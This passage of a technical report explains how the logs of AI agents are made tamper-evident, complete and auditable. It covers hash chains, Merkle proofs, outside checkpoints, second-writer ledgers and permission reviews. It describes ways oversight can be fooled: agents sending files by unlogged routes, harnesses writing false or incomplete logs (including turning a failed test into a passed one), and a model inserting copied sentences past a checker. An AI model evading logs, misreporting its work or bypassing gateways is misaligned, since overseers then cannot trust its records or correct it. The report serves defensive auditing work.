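An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the lawyer has a checkpoint with the root and wants to confirm entry 3, the email with the contract. The firm sends the lawyer entry 3 and two hashes, $t_4$ and $t_{12}$. The lawyer hashes entry 3 to get $t_3$, combines it with $t_4$ to get $t_{34}$, and combines $t_{12}$ with $t_{34}$ to get the root. If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, entry 3 is in the log and has not changed. The lawyer does not need to read any other entry, which matters when a log contains information about several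 clients.

Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. The length of a proof for $N$ records is therefore proportional to $\log_2 N$ (*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, 2019). Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, a proof for a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of a log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the client received the root $t_{12}$ when the log had two entries and $t_{1234}$ when it had four. The firm sends the client $t_{34}$. The client combines the old root with this hash, and if the result is $t_{1234}$, the first two entries have not changed. Other sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof is short even for a large log.

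An auditor needs both kinds of proof. The firm could sign a root on Monday that includes the email to the stranger and another on Tuesday that leaves it out. Each tree would be valid on its own, and the firm could give correct inclusion proofs for everything in Tuesday's version. To detect the missing email, the auditor would have to ask the firm to prove that Tuesday's log extends Monday's, which the firm could not do.

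Merkle trees can also help a firm delete personal data on schedule. Crosby and Wallach extend their design so that a firm can delete old events from a log under rules agreed in advance and still prove that it deleted no others. In a simple hash chain, an auditor cannot recalculate the fingerprint of an entry once its contents are deleted.

### Checkpoints outside the firm

A checkpoint protects the log only if someone later compares it with the log. Crosby and Wallach design their system for a completely untrusted logger and assume at least one honest auditor. Whoever submits an event receives a signed checkpoint and must immediately pass it to auditors. Otherwise, the submitter and the logger could later agree to undo the event. If the logger can predict that nobody will check a checkpoint, it can tamper with whatever that checkpoint covers without being detected.

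The auditors also need to compare checkpoints with each other, because the firm could keep two versions of its log (a *fork*) and show one to the client and the other to a regulator. Each version passes every internal check, so the client and the regulator will discover the difference only if they exchange checkpoints or the firm has to publish them in one place.

Certificate Transparency applies these ideas to the web through public logs of the certificates that websites present to prove their identity. When someone submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed, dated promise to add it to a Merkle tree within a fixed maximum time. The submitter can use the promise as evidence if the certificate never appears. Other parties monitor the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued. An agent's gateway could similarly hold an email until the log returns a signed receipt.

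The time between checkpoints determines how much an attacker can rewrite. If the firm sends the client a checkpoint every hour and an attacker takes over the machine at 14:50, the entries made since the 14:00 checkpoint have no outside protection. Forward-secure keys can protect those entries from an intruder, but not from the firm. Schneier and Kelsey treat the interval as a setting that administrators should adjust to the risk, so if they expected a break-in every minute, the machine would have to send its entries at least once a minute.

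Where a fast and reliable connection is always available, Schneier and Kelsey prefer to send each complete entry to the trusted machine as it occurs. If the email to the stranger is missing from the log, this copy preserves the email's contents, while a checkpoint can only show that it is missing. The disadvantage is that the other party then stores the firm's confidential data, at least in encrypted form.

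A firm with many agents can also use each agent's log to protect the others. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that logging machines regularly exchange the latest values of their hash chains and record the values they receive in their own logs. An attacker who alters one log then has to alter the others too to hide the change. The firm's own administrators may still be able to do that if they control all the machines.

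### A test on agent logs

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines several of these methods in a system for AI agents and tests what each one adds. The recorder converts every event to a fixed format before calculating a fingerprint. Otherwise, two programs could write the same event with its fields in a different order and get different fingerprints, which would look like tampering.

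The recorder links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for each batch, or *epoch*, of 100 events. It links the batches by computing a checkpoint value $R_t = H(M_t \| R_{t-1})$, where $M_t$ is the Merkle root of batch $t$, so a missing batch breaks the sequence. Only this 32-byte value leaves the firm. The recorder keeps the contents of each event in a separate encrypted store, with one key per event, so the firm can open three events out of a thousand for an auditor and keep the rest closed. An auditor who obtains the key for a complete batch, for example by subpoena, can read everything in it.

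The researchers altered a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two. Plain logging detected no alterations. The other results were:

| Alteration | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With an outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Change the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a second version | 0% | 0% | 100% |

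In this design, each event contains the fingerprint of the one before it. No event follows the last one to store its fingerprint, so a change to it goes undetected. The researchers edited events at ten positions, including the last, and the chain detected nine of the changes, or 90%. That figure depends on which positions they chose. If they had edited each of the 10,000 events in turn, the chain would have missed only one.

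The perfect scores for the Merkle trees apply only to an attacker who changes an event but leaves the stored fingerprints alone. An attacker who recalculates the chain and the trees would create a valid new log, as in the toy example, and only the outside checkpoint would reveal it. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting that the end of the log is missing after a break-in requires copies on another machine. Their system also cannot protect an event that never reached the recorder.

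### Blockchain or an ordinary witness?

Agent Flight Recorder *anchors* its checkpoints, meaning that it publishes them on a *blockchain*, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. The main advantage is that two parties in a dispute do not have to agree in advance on who will keep the checkpoints. Anyone who has the event and its Merkle proof can check them against the published checkpoint, even if the firm has since gone out of business.

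Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 costs $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They measured the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network, but assumed the fees and an Ether price of $2,500. If the agent produces one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of events without an outside checkpoint. Batches of ten reduce this to ten seconds but raise the costs to $68,850 and $22.95 respectively.

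A blockchain is one of several places where a firm can leave a checkpoint. The table compares four of them for the consulting firm.

| Keeper of the checkpoint | What the parties must settle beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The client and the lawyer | How the firm will send checkpoints, and which key it signs with | They may lose the checkpoints or never compare them |
| A timestamping authority, which signs and dates fingerprints | Which authority to trust | The authority could make a mistake or collude with the firm |
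| A public transparency log | Which log to trust | The log's operator could show people different versions |
| A public blockchain | Which account and contract belong to the firm | Fees vary, and the network may be unavailable |

Bindschaedler and colleagues report that anchoring was the only configuration they evaluated that allowed neutral verification. However, they did not test a timestamping authority, a transparency log or any other outside witness, so the experiment cannot show that a blockchain works better than these. They recommend a hash chain with write-once storage for internal audits, and say that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

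Using a blockchain also requires some agreement. The firm has to announce which account it uses, or it could maintain two logs under two accounts and later present whichever suits it. It also has to keep the events and proofs available, because nobody can tell from the published value alone what the agent did. And it can delay a checkpoint while it rewrites recent entries, unless someone watches for late checkpoints.

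The consulting firm already deals with its client and the lawyer, so it can send both of them a signed checkpoint every hour at almost no cost. The firm could then rewrite the log undetected only if each of them lost their copies or cooperated. A blockchain is more useful when agents from organisations with no existing relationship deal with each other and no one can predict who might end up in a dispute.

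### How much protection slows an agent down

Hashing and signing take very little time compared with running a language model. Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging. The event that completed each batch took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder must then build the tree and sign the checkpoint. A production system could do some of this in the background. Each record grew from 272 to 512 bytes.

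The cryptography takes a similar amount of time in other systems. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports about 102 microseconds to create a signature, 89 to verify one and less than 15 to extend a hash chain. *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 events per second in a hash chain on one processor core. Recording an event this way took 93 times as long as adding it to an unprotected list in memory, but adding to a list takes almost no time. All the security checks in Agent Trust Infrastructure, including those unrelated to the log, took about 174 microseconds for a request with one tool call.

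Saving the record can take much longer than protecting it. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) measured 39 to 56 microseconds for a hash-chained log entry in memory, but 6.34 milliseconds in a real product that wrote the entry to a database. The second figure is the median of only 20 measurements, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than a hundredfold.

The larger totals also include work that has little to do with protecting a log. *Proof of Execution* (2026) adds about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, of which the gateway's decision takes 1.1 and sealing the record takes 0.8. This made a minimal task 65.9% slower but a set of concurrent tasks only 4.4% slower. Nian and colleagues cite a median of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, which includes extracting the arguments, a network round trip and the policy decision. The slowest 1% of Aegis's calls took at least 23.1 milliseconds.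 Aegis also signs and chains its records.

Developers took most of these measurements on their own systems, often on a single computer, and Agent Trust Infrastructure makes no claim about heavy loads. The 2009 prototype by Crosby and Wallach recorded 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware handled the signatures, and could answer more than 8,000 audit requests per second. A single agent that waits a second or more for each model response would stay far below these rates.

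## Does an unaltered log show everything the agent did?

A hash chain or an outside checkpoint protects a log entry once the harness writes it. Suppose the example agent emails the complete folder to a stranger and the harness never logs the email. The chain still has no broken link, the signatures are valid and the checkpoint matches, because nobody has changed the log.

A log can therefore pass every test for alteration and still mislead its reader. It needs three separate properties:

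- **Integrity:** nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the harness wrote them.
- **Completeness:** every relevant action has an entry.
- **Truth:** each entry was correct when the harness wrote it.

Financial auditors also check separately whether the recorded events happened (*occurrence*) and whether every event was recorded (*completeness*). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites the auditing standard ISA 315 for this distinction.

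### Files that Copilot read without a trace

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, can summarise files that the signed-in user is allowed to open. When it does, the customer's audit log should name the file. In July 2025, Zack Korman was testing a product that relies on those logs when he noticed that some accesses were missing. He could reproduce the gap by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. According to Korman's own account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, this worked on any file, so an employee could read confidential documents through Copilot without those accesses being logged before leaving for a competitor.

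Korman reported the problem at once. Microsoft rated it "important" and told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that it had no plans to inform customers. heise's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, who founded an AI start-up, had described the same fault at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year earlier.

After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tried a similar prompt, and the audit record listed the files Copilot had read, which confirms the repair. The best evidence for the original fault is that Microsoft rated and fixed it. Nobody has shown how often it occurred. Korman first met the problem by accident and therefore believes that most customers' logs are incomplete, but he could not provide a screenshot of an accidental case.

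Entries about permissions can go missing too. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, tested Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. She created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of events it should contain. Four kinds of change were missing: removing the requirement to log in, switching off a separate log of conversations, sharing the agent and publishing a new version. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to the public, turned off the conversation log and extracted the agent's data without leaving a record of the changes or the conversations.

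Microsoft repaired all four by October 2025, but in later tests two of them again appeared only sometimes or not at all. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Any firm can repeat Knowles's test by performing a known action and checking the log for its entry, but this finds gaps only for the actions it tries.

### Harnesses that omit entries

SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but the saved log omits both the reply and the rejection. The same happens when the harness rejects an argument in a call. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran unmodified SWE-agent with the model GPT-5.5 and found such gaps in 19 of 28 runs.

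This fault hid what the agent had attempted, which matters if the attempt was to email a stranger. It did not hide any change to a file, because the refused calls never took effect. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses against an outside record of the same runs. They found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent, and nothing in a log indicated whether it was one of them.

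They also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote the log itself and, in one case, also calculated its checksum. The other thirteen had no such log. A language model made these judgments and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from another company also found no framework that met the standard. People checked a sample of the audit's other judgments but none of these sixteen. The selection leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and thirteen of the sixteen frameworks come from a survey of programming agents, so the results cannot show what a commercial email agent records.

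To find out whether tamper protection would help, the researchers modified another programming harness, aider, to write false logs protected by a hash chain. In 14 runs aider omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because aider calculated the fingerprints from the false logs, so they matched.

Dai and colleagues call this kind of log *hearsay*, after the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove it.

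### Two histories that leave the same log

Better cryptography cannot close this gap, as Zhao proves under a simple model. In the model, the *audited party* (the agent and the team that runs it) writes and signs its own log. It may omit actions but never invents any. *Independent writers*, such as another team's mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot change their records.

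Suppose the firm claims that every email its agent sent on Monday had a valid grant. Here are two possible histories of that day:

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | The contract and a summary, both to the lawyer | The same two, plus the complete folder to a stranger |
| Emails with a valid grant | Both | Two of three |
| The agent's log | Contract, summary | Contract, summary |
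| The gateway's log | Contract, summary | Contract, summary, folder |
| The firm's claim | True | False |

An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same entries in both cases. Zhao calls a method of judging claims *sound* if it never confirms a false claim or rejects a true one. Under Lemma 1 in the paper, a sound method must answer "undecidable" if two possible histories leave the same records and the claim is true in only one of them. The method works only from the records, so it gives the same answer for both histories. Confirming the claim would be wrong in history 2, and rejecting it would be wrong in history 1.

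The *coverage corollary* extends this to every log that has no independent counterpart. If, whatever happened on Monday, the agent could have sent one more forbidden email without changing any independent record that the auditor reads, then no sound method can ever confirm the claim. If the claim is false, confirming it is an error. If it is true, the agent could have sent one extra forbidden email and left it out of its log. The records would be the same but the claim would be false, so Lemma 1 applies.

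It also follows that, under the same assumption, signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the agent's entries cannot justify confirming the claim. They can show that the entries are unaltered, but not that the log is complete. The missing email was never among the signed entries, so it changes neither their fingerprints nor the checkpoint. Numbering the entries does not help either, because an unlogged email never receives a number.

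The claim is easier to disprove than to confirm. One email sent without a grant disproves it, even if half the log is missing, but the auditor needs a complete list of grants from the authorization server. In history 2, the gateway shows that the folder left the firm, but only the list of grants shows that nobody had authorised it.

The proofs show that an auditor needs an independent record, but that record may not be enough, since some emails might bypass the gateway. The assumption that the audited party never invents entries is also generous, as aider's false logs illustrate. The impossibility results hold without it, because invented entries only add more ways for the log to be wrong. Disproof becomes weaker, however, since a violation that appears only in the agent's own log might not have happened.

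### Can a careful reader notice?

In practice, an omission may leave traces, such as a reference by the model to a result that is not in the log. Dai and colleagues therefore tested how well readers detect altered logs.

The researchers ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. Eight tasks recreated failures from real software, and six came from a public set of programming problems. They ran each harness on each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for 140 runs. They then repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5 for another 84 runs.

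The reading test used 115 logs from the Claude runs and a copy of each in which one item had been removed, changed or invented. Three language models judged the originals and the copies in separate sessions. Twenty people also took part, with three judging each log and the majority deciding.

| Reader | Altered logs detected | Omissions detected | Clean logs called altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 39% | 5% |
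| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 83% | 42% |
| Human majority | 37% | 35% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations but also raised false alarms on two in five clean logs. DeepSeek flagged logs with omissions at almost the same rate as clean logs, so its flags were almost no evidence that something was missing.

These figures apply to careful alterations, and cruder ones would be easier to find. The researchers revised their editing program five times, until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when given both versions side by side.

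The models did no better on the incomplete logs that aider had written. When asked directly whether each log was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 logs that were missing a reply and 5 of 13 faithful logs. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 faithful ones. But Claude caught all 14 invented sentences, each of which reported a test whose output was not in the log. DeepSeek rejected 11 of the 14 logs with invented sentences, the same number as it rejected among the faithful logs.

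The same models were good at diagnosing software faults from logs. With the log and two reference files, they identified the fault in 74% to 91% of the Claude runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. A firm could easily mistake this skill for an ability to verify the log.

The models also overestimated how much of their evidence went beyond the agent's own words. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and label those that rested on something else. Claude gave this label to 87% of its passages, Gemini to 96% and DeepSeek to 94%, but a mechanical check found that only 69%, 41% and 48% qualified. The check also accepted tool output that the harness itself had recorded. Only 16% to 22% of the quoted passages came from a source outside the harness.

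### Comparing the log with a second record

A *second writer* is a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. Dai and colleagues built one around two things that a harness has to do, which are to call the model and to act on its surroundings. It works as follows:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model copies every request and reply.
2. The sandbox records every program that starts and every file that changes. Together with the proxy's copies, this forms a *ledger* that the harness cannot edit.
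3. After the run, a program looks for each item from the ledger in the harness's log. If an item is missing there, the harness omitted it.
4. The program then looks for each item from the log in the ledger. If an item has no match there, the harness invented or changed it.

Each log format needs a short rule for splitting it into items and a list of exemptions for text the harness legitimately writes. The comparison is mechanical because giving a model reader the ledger did not help it diagnose faults. The researchers did not test whether a reader with the ledger could find alterations.

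| Test | False or altered logs reported | Clean logs flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| False logs from aider | 28 of 28 | None |
| Claude runs, with the original log available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek runs, one log at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Later runs of two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

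The GPT-5.5 test is the most convincing because the researchers could not adjust the rules after seeing the logs. The zero refers to the search for invented or changed items. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84 logs, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from them. When the researchers compared clean logs with the ledger of a different run, the program flagged all 199, so the rules were not too lenient to detect anything.

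In the DeepSeek test, the program flagged about a third of the clean logs when it used only the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool output of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model. A firm that applies the method to a new log format should expect to spend a similar period correcting the exemptions.

The researchers then gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to insert false items undetected. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log succeeded, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence. After a one-line fix that let each ledger item match only once, the model failed in all 50 attempts of a second round. The stricter version wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

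A harness can also pass the same false information to both the model and the log. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a passed one before the result reached either of them, so the proxy logged the false result. The sandbox had separately recorded the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a failure had occurred. A record of the agent's conversation with the model is therefore not enough, because it shows what the harness sent to the model, which may differ from what happened.

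All these runs were short programming tasks on one operator's system. Nobody has measured how well the comparison works for an agent that sends email over weeks, or for a chain of agents from different firms.

### Where a second writer can sit

The consulting firm has several candidates for a second writer, and each would see a different part of the agent's work:

| Second writer | What it can confirm | What it misses |
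|---|---|---|
| Model provider, or a proxy in front of the model | What the model read and which tool calls it requested | Whether an email left the firm, and anything the harness does without the model |
| Sandbox | Programs that ran and files that changed | The content of a tool's output |
| Gateway | The recipient and attachment, if it records them | Calls that take another route |
| Authorization server | Grants and approvals | Whether the agent used them |
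| Mail service | Messages that it accepted | File reads, and messages sent through another service |
| The lawyer | Emails that arrived | Emails to anyone else |

Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and comparing the records routinely. The firm's main concern is a document reaching the wrong person, so the gateway or the mail service is the most useful second writer. For the example agent, a nightly program could check that each external email at the gateway has an entry in the harness's log, and that each entry for an external email has a matching email at the gateway. Without the second check, the firm would not notice an entry for an email that was never sent.

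Comparing the gateway's log with the harness's cannot reveal an action that neither recorded. If the agent can run code and open network connections, it could send the folder through an outside mail service, and the two logs would still match. The firm has to block routes that bypass the gateway. Dai and colleagues did this in the GPT-5.5 runs by confining each run to a network whose only exit was the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded.

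If the same administrators control the harness and the gateway, they can delete the record of an email from both logs. To address this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. This is possible only if the provider stores the calls and makes them available, and it covers only what passed between the harness and the model.

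In the Copilot case, Microsoft ran the assistant, stored the files and kept the audit log. Pistachio explains that the log records a file read through Copilot as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access by the user. Korman considers this correct, since the user did not open the file directly. As a result, though, customers had no ordinary access entry to compare with the Copilot record when that record omitted the file.

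**Shared accounts.** Zhao describes an invented case in which an agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The authorization server has no grant for the fourth email, but nobody can tell whether the agent broke the rules without knowing who sent it. The gateway could help identify the sender by recording which program sent each message.

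In the GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it was used to check. The researchers' implementation took 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their entire log at each step and the ledger kept every copy. A second record raises the same privacy problem as the first, so Zhao advises keeping only the fields a check requires and limiting who can read them and for how long.

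### Logs that lose entries under load

Entries can disappear because several programs write to a log at the same time. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system that reviews an agent's actions before they run and records each decision and execution in a single file. When the tests ran one after another, the log captured every step. With several programs writing at once, it lost records without reporting an error:

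| Simultaneous writers | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Another 12 lines were torn, leaving only part of each entry readable. Jing fixed the problem by letting only one program write at a time and making the operating system save each entry to disk before continuing. Losses fell to zero in five repetitions with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Agents that wait seconds for a model's response would collide less often than programs in a load test, but a firm that tests its log with only one agent could still miss the fault.

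The program that read Jing's log also skipped damaged lines without warning. An auditor would see a shorter log with no sign that lines were missing, so the system needs a separate check that counts the lines the program cannot read.

A long log can also slow the agent. Jing's system searches its log before an action to see whether someone has already used an approval. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would fill 50,000 lines within a month or two. At that length, finding a recent record took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Reading the file backwards reduced these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds, but an attacker could still slow the system by repeatedly asking for very old records.

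These measurements come from one researcher's system on a single Windows computer, so the percentages will differ elsewhere. The risk of losing entries is greater for a gateway than for a harness because many agents may write to the gateway's log at once. If the gateway loses entries under load, a firm comparing the two logs will wrongly conclude that some emails in the harness's log were invented, and it won't notice an email missing from both. Before relying on the gateway as a second writer, the firm should send it a known number of calls from as many simultaneous agents as it plans to run, then count the log entries.

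## How does an auditor check permissions and their use?

An auditor can check an agent in two ways. A *permission review* compares what the agent may do with what its task needs. It relies mainly on the agent's configuration and its list of grants, which don't show what the agent did. A *conduct audit* tests a statement about what the agent did, such as that a person approved every email it sent outside the firm in March. It requires records of those emails and approvals, and it can miss an excessive permission that the agent has not used yet.

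### Reviewing what the agent may do

For each permission, the reviewer asks who is responsible for the agent, which task needs the permission and whether a narrower one would be enough. Suppose the consulting firm reviews the example agent after six months and finds four permissions:

| Permission | Does the task need it? | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the client's folder | Yes | Keep it until the work for this client ends |
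| Send email to any address | Only to the lawyer | Limit the recipient to the lawyer |
| Read a second client's folder, for a job that took one day | Not any more | Withdraw it |
| Use a database token that two other programs share | Nobody knows | Find out what each program needs, then issue separate tokens |

The email permission is the easiest to get wrong. The agent needs to send email, so a reviewer who checks only tool names will approve the permission and miss that it doesn't limit who can receive the email. The agent's access to the second client's folder is a standing permission that remained after the task it was granted for ended.

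Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* explains that when a retired agent shares a token with two programs that are still running, nobody can tell which permissions belong to the agent and which belong to the other programs. The usage records may not help, because all three can look like one caller. If the reviewer withdraws the token, the other two programs stop working.

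Agents without an owner are even harder to review. Anyone with the right tool can create an agent, so a firm may have agents that nobody answers for. The reviewer then has no one to ask about an agent's task, and so can't compare its permissions with what it needs. Withdrawing all its permissions is risky, since another system may rely on its work. In the article's example, an agent keeps a customer record current, and a renewal system reads that record every Monday. If someone deletes the agent, the firm later sends a quote based on old data. The article recommends giving each agent a named owner and a review date on its first day.

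The reviewer should take the list of permissions from the authorization server and the services themselves, because an agent can disappear from a firm's inventory months before its credentials stop working. For a retired agent, the reviewer can compare the time when the firm disabled its identity with the time of the last action under that identity. If the last action came later, some credential still works. Help Net Security published this advice in an opinion piece from a supplier of compliance software, which gives no figures on how common such leftover credentials are.

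Records of use can suggest which permissions to withdraw, but they can also mislead. If the agent emails the lawyer only at the end of each quarter, two months of records will make the email permission look unnecessary. If a planted instruction made the agent open the second client's folder last week, the records will make that permission look necessary even though the agent's work didn't require it.

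### Can software find excess permissions?

A firm with hundreds of agents would want a program to do some of this work. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such programs on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The programs had to flag *capabilities*, such as tools, that an agent's stated task or role did not need.

The benchmark scores them with F1, which combines *precision* $P$, the share of flags that are correct, and *recall* $R$, the share of excess capabilities that the program finds:

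$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A program can get a respectable F1 by flagging every capability as unneeded, without examining any of them. If an agent has ten capabilities and does not need four of them, flagging all ten gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57. A useful program has to score higher than flagging everything would.

The benchmark's main scanner combines five rules that cite guidance from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. With all the configurations pooled, it scored 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging everything. It found 91% of the excess capabilities, but these figures imply a precision of about 0.51, so a firm that withdrew every permission it flagged would remove almost one necessary permission for each unnecessary one.

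Zhao reran the test and reports the scores for each source:

| Source of the configurations | How the researchers decided what was excess | Flag everything | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI agents | Language models judged it | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n workflow templates | Language models judged it | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| MCP servers | Language models judged it | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| InjecAgent, a set of simulated attacks | The attacker's tools counted as excess | 0.750 | 0.961 |
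| SWE-agent runs | The agent did not use the capability in one run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Synthetic configurations | The researchers added excess permissions | 0.763 | 0.842 |

The scanner scored best on InjecAgent, but that score is the least informative because each configuration lists the tool the user needs before the attacker's tools. A rule that flags every tool except the first, without reading any names, scores a perfect 1.000. On MCP servers and SWE-agent runs, the scanner did slightly worse than flagging everything. The SWE-agent labels also mark a capability as unnecessary if the agent did not use it in one run, which may be wrong, as with the quarterly email.

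The results for CrewAI and n8n are the best evidence that the scanner can detect something real. But the labels for which capabilities were excess came from two language models, and the two sets of labels matched less often than they did for MCP servers. Zhao and colleagues have not yet had people check a sample of the labels.

A language model that had not helped create the labels scored somewhat higher than the scanner (0.695 against 0.648) on the 1,182 configurations that both judged. The model scored 0.972 on the synthetic configurations and 0.990 on InjecAgent, but between 0.362 and 0.744 on the three sources that other models had labelled.

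These programs are good enough to suggest where a human reviewer should look first, but not to withdraw permissions on their own. The benchmark covers only whether an agent needs a capability at all, so it cannot show whether a program would detect that the example agent is allowed to email any address but needs to email only one.

### Turning a statement into an auditable claim

"A person approves every external email" sounds like something an auditor could check. But it leaves open which emails count, what approval means and where the evidence is. Under Zhao's definition, a claim about an agent is *auditable* if it specifies four things:

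1. the policy and its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to get, and who writes each one;
4. the rule for reaching a verdict from those records.

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of the four items. The definition adapts a step from professional assurance work, where a practitioner first checks that the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. The firm and the auditor should settle all four items before anyone reads the records. Otherwise, the firm could choose whichever meaning of "approves" its logs satisfy.

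For a claim that every covered action met a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one covered action violated the policy.
- **Supported:** the records cover every such action, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Nian and colleagues' framework also allows an undecidable result, but only for individual actions. A claim about a whole month also needs evidence that no email is missing from the count. The agent's own log cannot provide that evidence, so an auditor who finds no violation has not yet shown that the claim is true.

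### The March emails

Zhao gives a constructed case of a firm whose agent, like the example agent, summarises a folder and emails documents from it. Policy P-7, version 3, applies to emails that carry attachments outside the firm. The authorization server must issue a grant for each email, specifying the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and a grant the agent obtains on its own behalf does not count.

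The auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met this policy. This claim is narrower than the firm's original statement because it doesn't cover emails without attachments or the text of emails that have them.

The evidence comes from three writers. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server records grants, and the mail gateway records deliveries and calculates each attachment's hash for itself. Zhao considers five states of this evidence:

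| State | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: configuration only | Not available | Not available | Not available | Claim undecidable |
| B: email tx-19 | Names grant g-5531 | A user, Alvarez, approved that grant at 10:02:11 | Delivery at 10:02:15, with the approved recipient and hash | Email complied |
| C: email tx-23 | Confirmation in the chat window, no grant | Complete, with no grant for this email | Delivery to an outside press address | Email violated P-7, so the claim is contradicted |
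| D: email tx-31 | No grant and no correlation identifier | Lost for that hour | No evidence of a grant | Email undecidable |
| E: a fourth email | Valid signatures, but only three emails | No grant for the fourth email | Four emails from the agent's account | Fourth email undecidable |

In state A, the auditor has the list of tools and the approval settings. From these, the auditor can see that someone configured an approval step and that the agent may email any domain, even though its task involves one outside lawyer. The second finding is useful for a permission review. But the list and settings contain no emails, so the auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy in March.

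In state B, three separately written records agree and the approval came before the delivery, which is enough to show that this one email was authorized. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in March to a grant in the same way.

State C contradicts the claim only because the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued the grant. In State D, the auditor also finds no grant, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Someone may have approved the email, so the auditor should not report a violation. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

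A person using the shared account may have sent the fourth email in state E, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim covers it.

The verdict for March is "contradicted", and it would be the same if the agent had broken the policy a thousand times. Financial auditors handle such cases with sampling and *materiality*, the judgment of whether an error is large enough to matter, but Zhao leaves both out. A firm that expects occasional failures could instead claim a maximum rate of violations, but supporting that claim would still require a way to account for emails missing from the agent's log.

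The verdict also does not explain why the agent emailed a press address. An investigator would have to find the step where the run went wrong, and language models often miss it. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45% of 126 failed runs in CatchBench. In repeated tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 named it in 45% to 50% of runs. These were failures at ordinary tasks, so the models might do better or worse on runs that broke permission rules.

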